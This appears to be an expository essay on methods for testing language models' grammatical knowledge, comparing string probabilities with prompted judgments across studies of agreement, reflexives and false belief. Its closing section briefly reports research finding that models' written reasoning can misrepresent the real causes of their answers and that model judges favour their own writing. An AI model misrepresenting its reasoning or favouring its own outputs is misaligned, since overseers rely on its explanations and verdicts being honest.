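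Andrew Lampinen applied the idea of matched conditions to grammar in response to *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021), in which Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues tested four GPT-2 models on sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red". In this sentence, one subject and verb ("man" and "holds") stand between another subject and its verb ("keys" and "are"). Lakretz and colleagues compared the models' probabilities for the correct and incorrect verb forms.

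Without "near the cabinet", the largest GPT-2 model made almost no errors. With those three words, all four models fell below chance on the inner verb in one condition, where the inner subject was singular and the other two nouns were plural. In an earlier experiment, people stayed above chance on sentences of this kind.

Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received nothing. He tested two versions of the language model Chinchilla, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, and put either two or eight example sentences before each test. Lappin summarizes the results:

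| Examples | Chinchilla, 7 billion parameters | Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two | At least as good as people, and better on the more complex sentences | Better than people on almost all the structures |
| Eight | Significantly better than with two | Significantly better than with two |

Lampinen also reanalyzed the human results. According to *Language Models as Models of Language*, people seemed to perform near chance the first few times they encountered the hardest structures, even after training. Sentences with these structures are rare in writing and almost absent from speech, so it isn't surprising that people need practice with them.

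Lampinen changed the model as well as the conditions, but size alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. Although Chinchilla is much larger than GPT-2, GPT-3 is larger still, and it also failed to beat chance on the difficult condition when given no examples. The examples could have taught the models something, but Lampinen notes that two of them contain less information than the instructions people received.

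Lakretz and colleagues measured string probabilities directly, and their result shows that this method can also underestimate a model's ability. Testing a rare structure in a sentence with no preceding text may be unfair, even when nobody asks the model a question.

### Four possible results

Testing a minimal pair with both string probability and a prompted judgment has four possible results, because a model can pass or fail each test. A model that guessed on both would produce each result on about a quarter of the pairs, so a result means little unless it recurs across many pairs that test the same rule.

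| String probability | Prompted judgment | Likely explanation | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model has learned the rule | It uses a shortcut or has memorized the pairs |
| Right | Wrong | It has learned the rule but can't apply it when asked | Its probabilities follow common word sequences |
| Wrong | Right | Something other than grammar distorts the probabilities | It has learned verdicts about such sentences, but not to follow the rule |
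| Wrong | Wrong | It hasn't learned the rule | The labels are wrong, or both tests lack some necessary context |

When a model's stated judgment and its internal probabilities are both right, the best further test is a set of sentences on which a shortcut would fail. *Language Models as Models of Language* describes a study of reflexive pronouns in GPT-2. In "The king persuaded the queen to defend herself", the pronoun refers to the nearest noun, and GPT-2 handled such sentences almost perfectly. In "The king promised the queen to defend himself", it refers to the more distant noun, and GPT-2 performed at chance. A researcher who had tested only the easier type would have given the model too much credit. A correct answer to a prompt can also mislead. Hu and Levy cite studies in which models succeeded even though the instructions were misleading or incoherent.

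A model can state the wrong judgment even when its probabilities are right. This can happen on false-belief tests, which ask what someone with a mistaken belief thinks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a base model may be unable to answer such a test in the required format but still show the ability in the probabilities it assigns to different endings. Examples in the prompt can show whether the format is the problem, but they should involve a different rule from the one being tested. If labeled examples of subject-verb agreement improve a model's judgments about syntactic islands, they have probably clarified the question rather than taught the answer.

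Light fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, raises the same difficulty. Firestone describes image networks that identified objects by texture and so labeled a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. After researchers trained them on images in which texture was useless, the networks used shape. Firestone concludes that they could have used shape all along, but the new training may have taught them to. To test for this in a language model, researchers could fine-tune one copy on judgments about a real rule and another on the same number of judgments about an invented rule. If the first copy learned much faster, it probably drew on what the model had learned before fine-tuning.

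When a model judges sentences correctly if prompted but its probabilities favor the wrong sentence, researchers can test a better-matched pair to see whether the sentences' content or an unusual format distorted the probabilities. They can also have the model write text in which the rule applies and count its errors. If it follows the rule when writing, the error came from the probability measure. If it breaks the rule but still identifies violations, it may have learned the verdicts from grammar books or linguistics papers. Testing it on new sentences would help rule out the possibility that it memorized the benchmark's labels.

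When the stated judgment and the internal probabilities are both wrong, missing knowledge is the more likely explanation, but a change to the test can still overturn it. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) tested what models predict when one character has a belief about an object's color and a second character knows the real color. The models had to complete a statement about what the second character thinks the first believes. Base models with up to 32 billion parameters failed, giving the real color instead. The base version of Qwen2.5 7B was right 9% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version 94%.

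Base models with 7 and 14 billion parameters reached the highest possible accuracy when the prompt included an explicit scaffold, meaning added structure to guide the answer. They therefore had the ability before tuning, but didn't use it on the plain version of the test.

If a model still fails after researchers have removed every obstacle they can identify, missing knowledge becomes a much stronger explanation. Firestone gives the example of nine image networks that performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. The networks easily learned whether shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, and they chose between the same two answers as people did, so neither poor vision nor a lack of suitable labels could explain their failure.

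### Comprehension and production

These explanations assume that a model has a single body of knowledge about each rule, and that both measures are meant to detect it. Pasternak describes a view that string probability measures this knowledge better. If models judge sentences using separate, explicit knowledge, that knowledge might be merely factual, like knowing a bread recipe. Even perfect judgments would then be little evidence of the model's own command of the language.

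Pasternak prefers the explanation that a model may use different knowledge to interpret input than to produce output. On this view, prompting a model is loosely like testing a person's comprehension, measuring string probabilities is loosely like testing their production, and neither is the true measure of what the model knows.

This would explain how a large model can judge unusual formatting well but assign it misleading probabilities. The division isn't clean, and Pasternak himself calls it "somewhat simplistic". To compute the probability of a sentence's last word, a model has to process all the earlier words as input, and its answer to a prompt is also output.

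The comparison also leaves out tests, common with people, that check comprehension without asking for a judgment about the sentence. A prompted judgment tests comprehension and explicit judgment together, so a model could understand a sentence and still fail. Pasternak suggests prompts that don't ask about language, such as programming tasks. A simple question about meaning could also work. For example, one could give the model "Lucy only SWAM yesterday" and ask whether Lucy also ran yesterday. A model that answers correctly but can't say whether the stress is acceptable in context understands the sentence but has trouble with the judgment.

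If Pasternak is right, the fourth premise is false. A failed judgment could show that a model lacks the knowledge it needs to interpret a sentence, but it would be weak evidence about whether the model can write such sentences correctly.

### Checking another model's work

Someone who uses a model to check another model's work needs correct verdicts, and knowledge that the judge has but fails to use doesn't help them. The reason for a wrong verdict still matters because it determines the remedy. Moving the cut-off between "Yes" and "No" can correct a bias toward one answer, and examples can clarify the question, but neither is likely to supply much missing knowledge.

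Asking the judge to explain its verdict may not reveal the reason. Hu and Levy cite a study by Turpin and colleagues, who found that models' written reasoning can systematically misrepresent what caused their answers.

A judge can also be biased. Pasternak cites work by Panickssery and colleagues on models that recognize and favor their own writing when they evaluate texts. Using a different model as the judge should reduce this problem, but different models can have the same weaknesses. In Tang and Qu's study, large models' judgments tended to fail on the same sentence pairs as small models' string probabilities. If the same pattern holds for other kinds of work, a judge will tend to miss the errors that the model it evaluates is most likely to make. Developers can measure this by collecting errors that people have found in that model's work and counting how many the judge detects.
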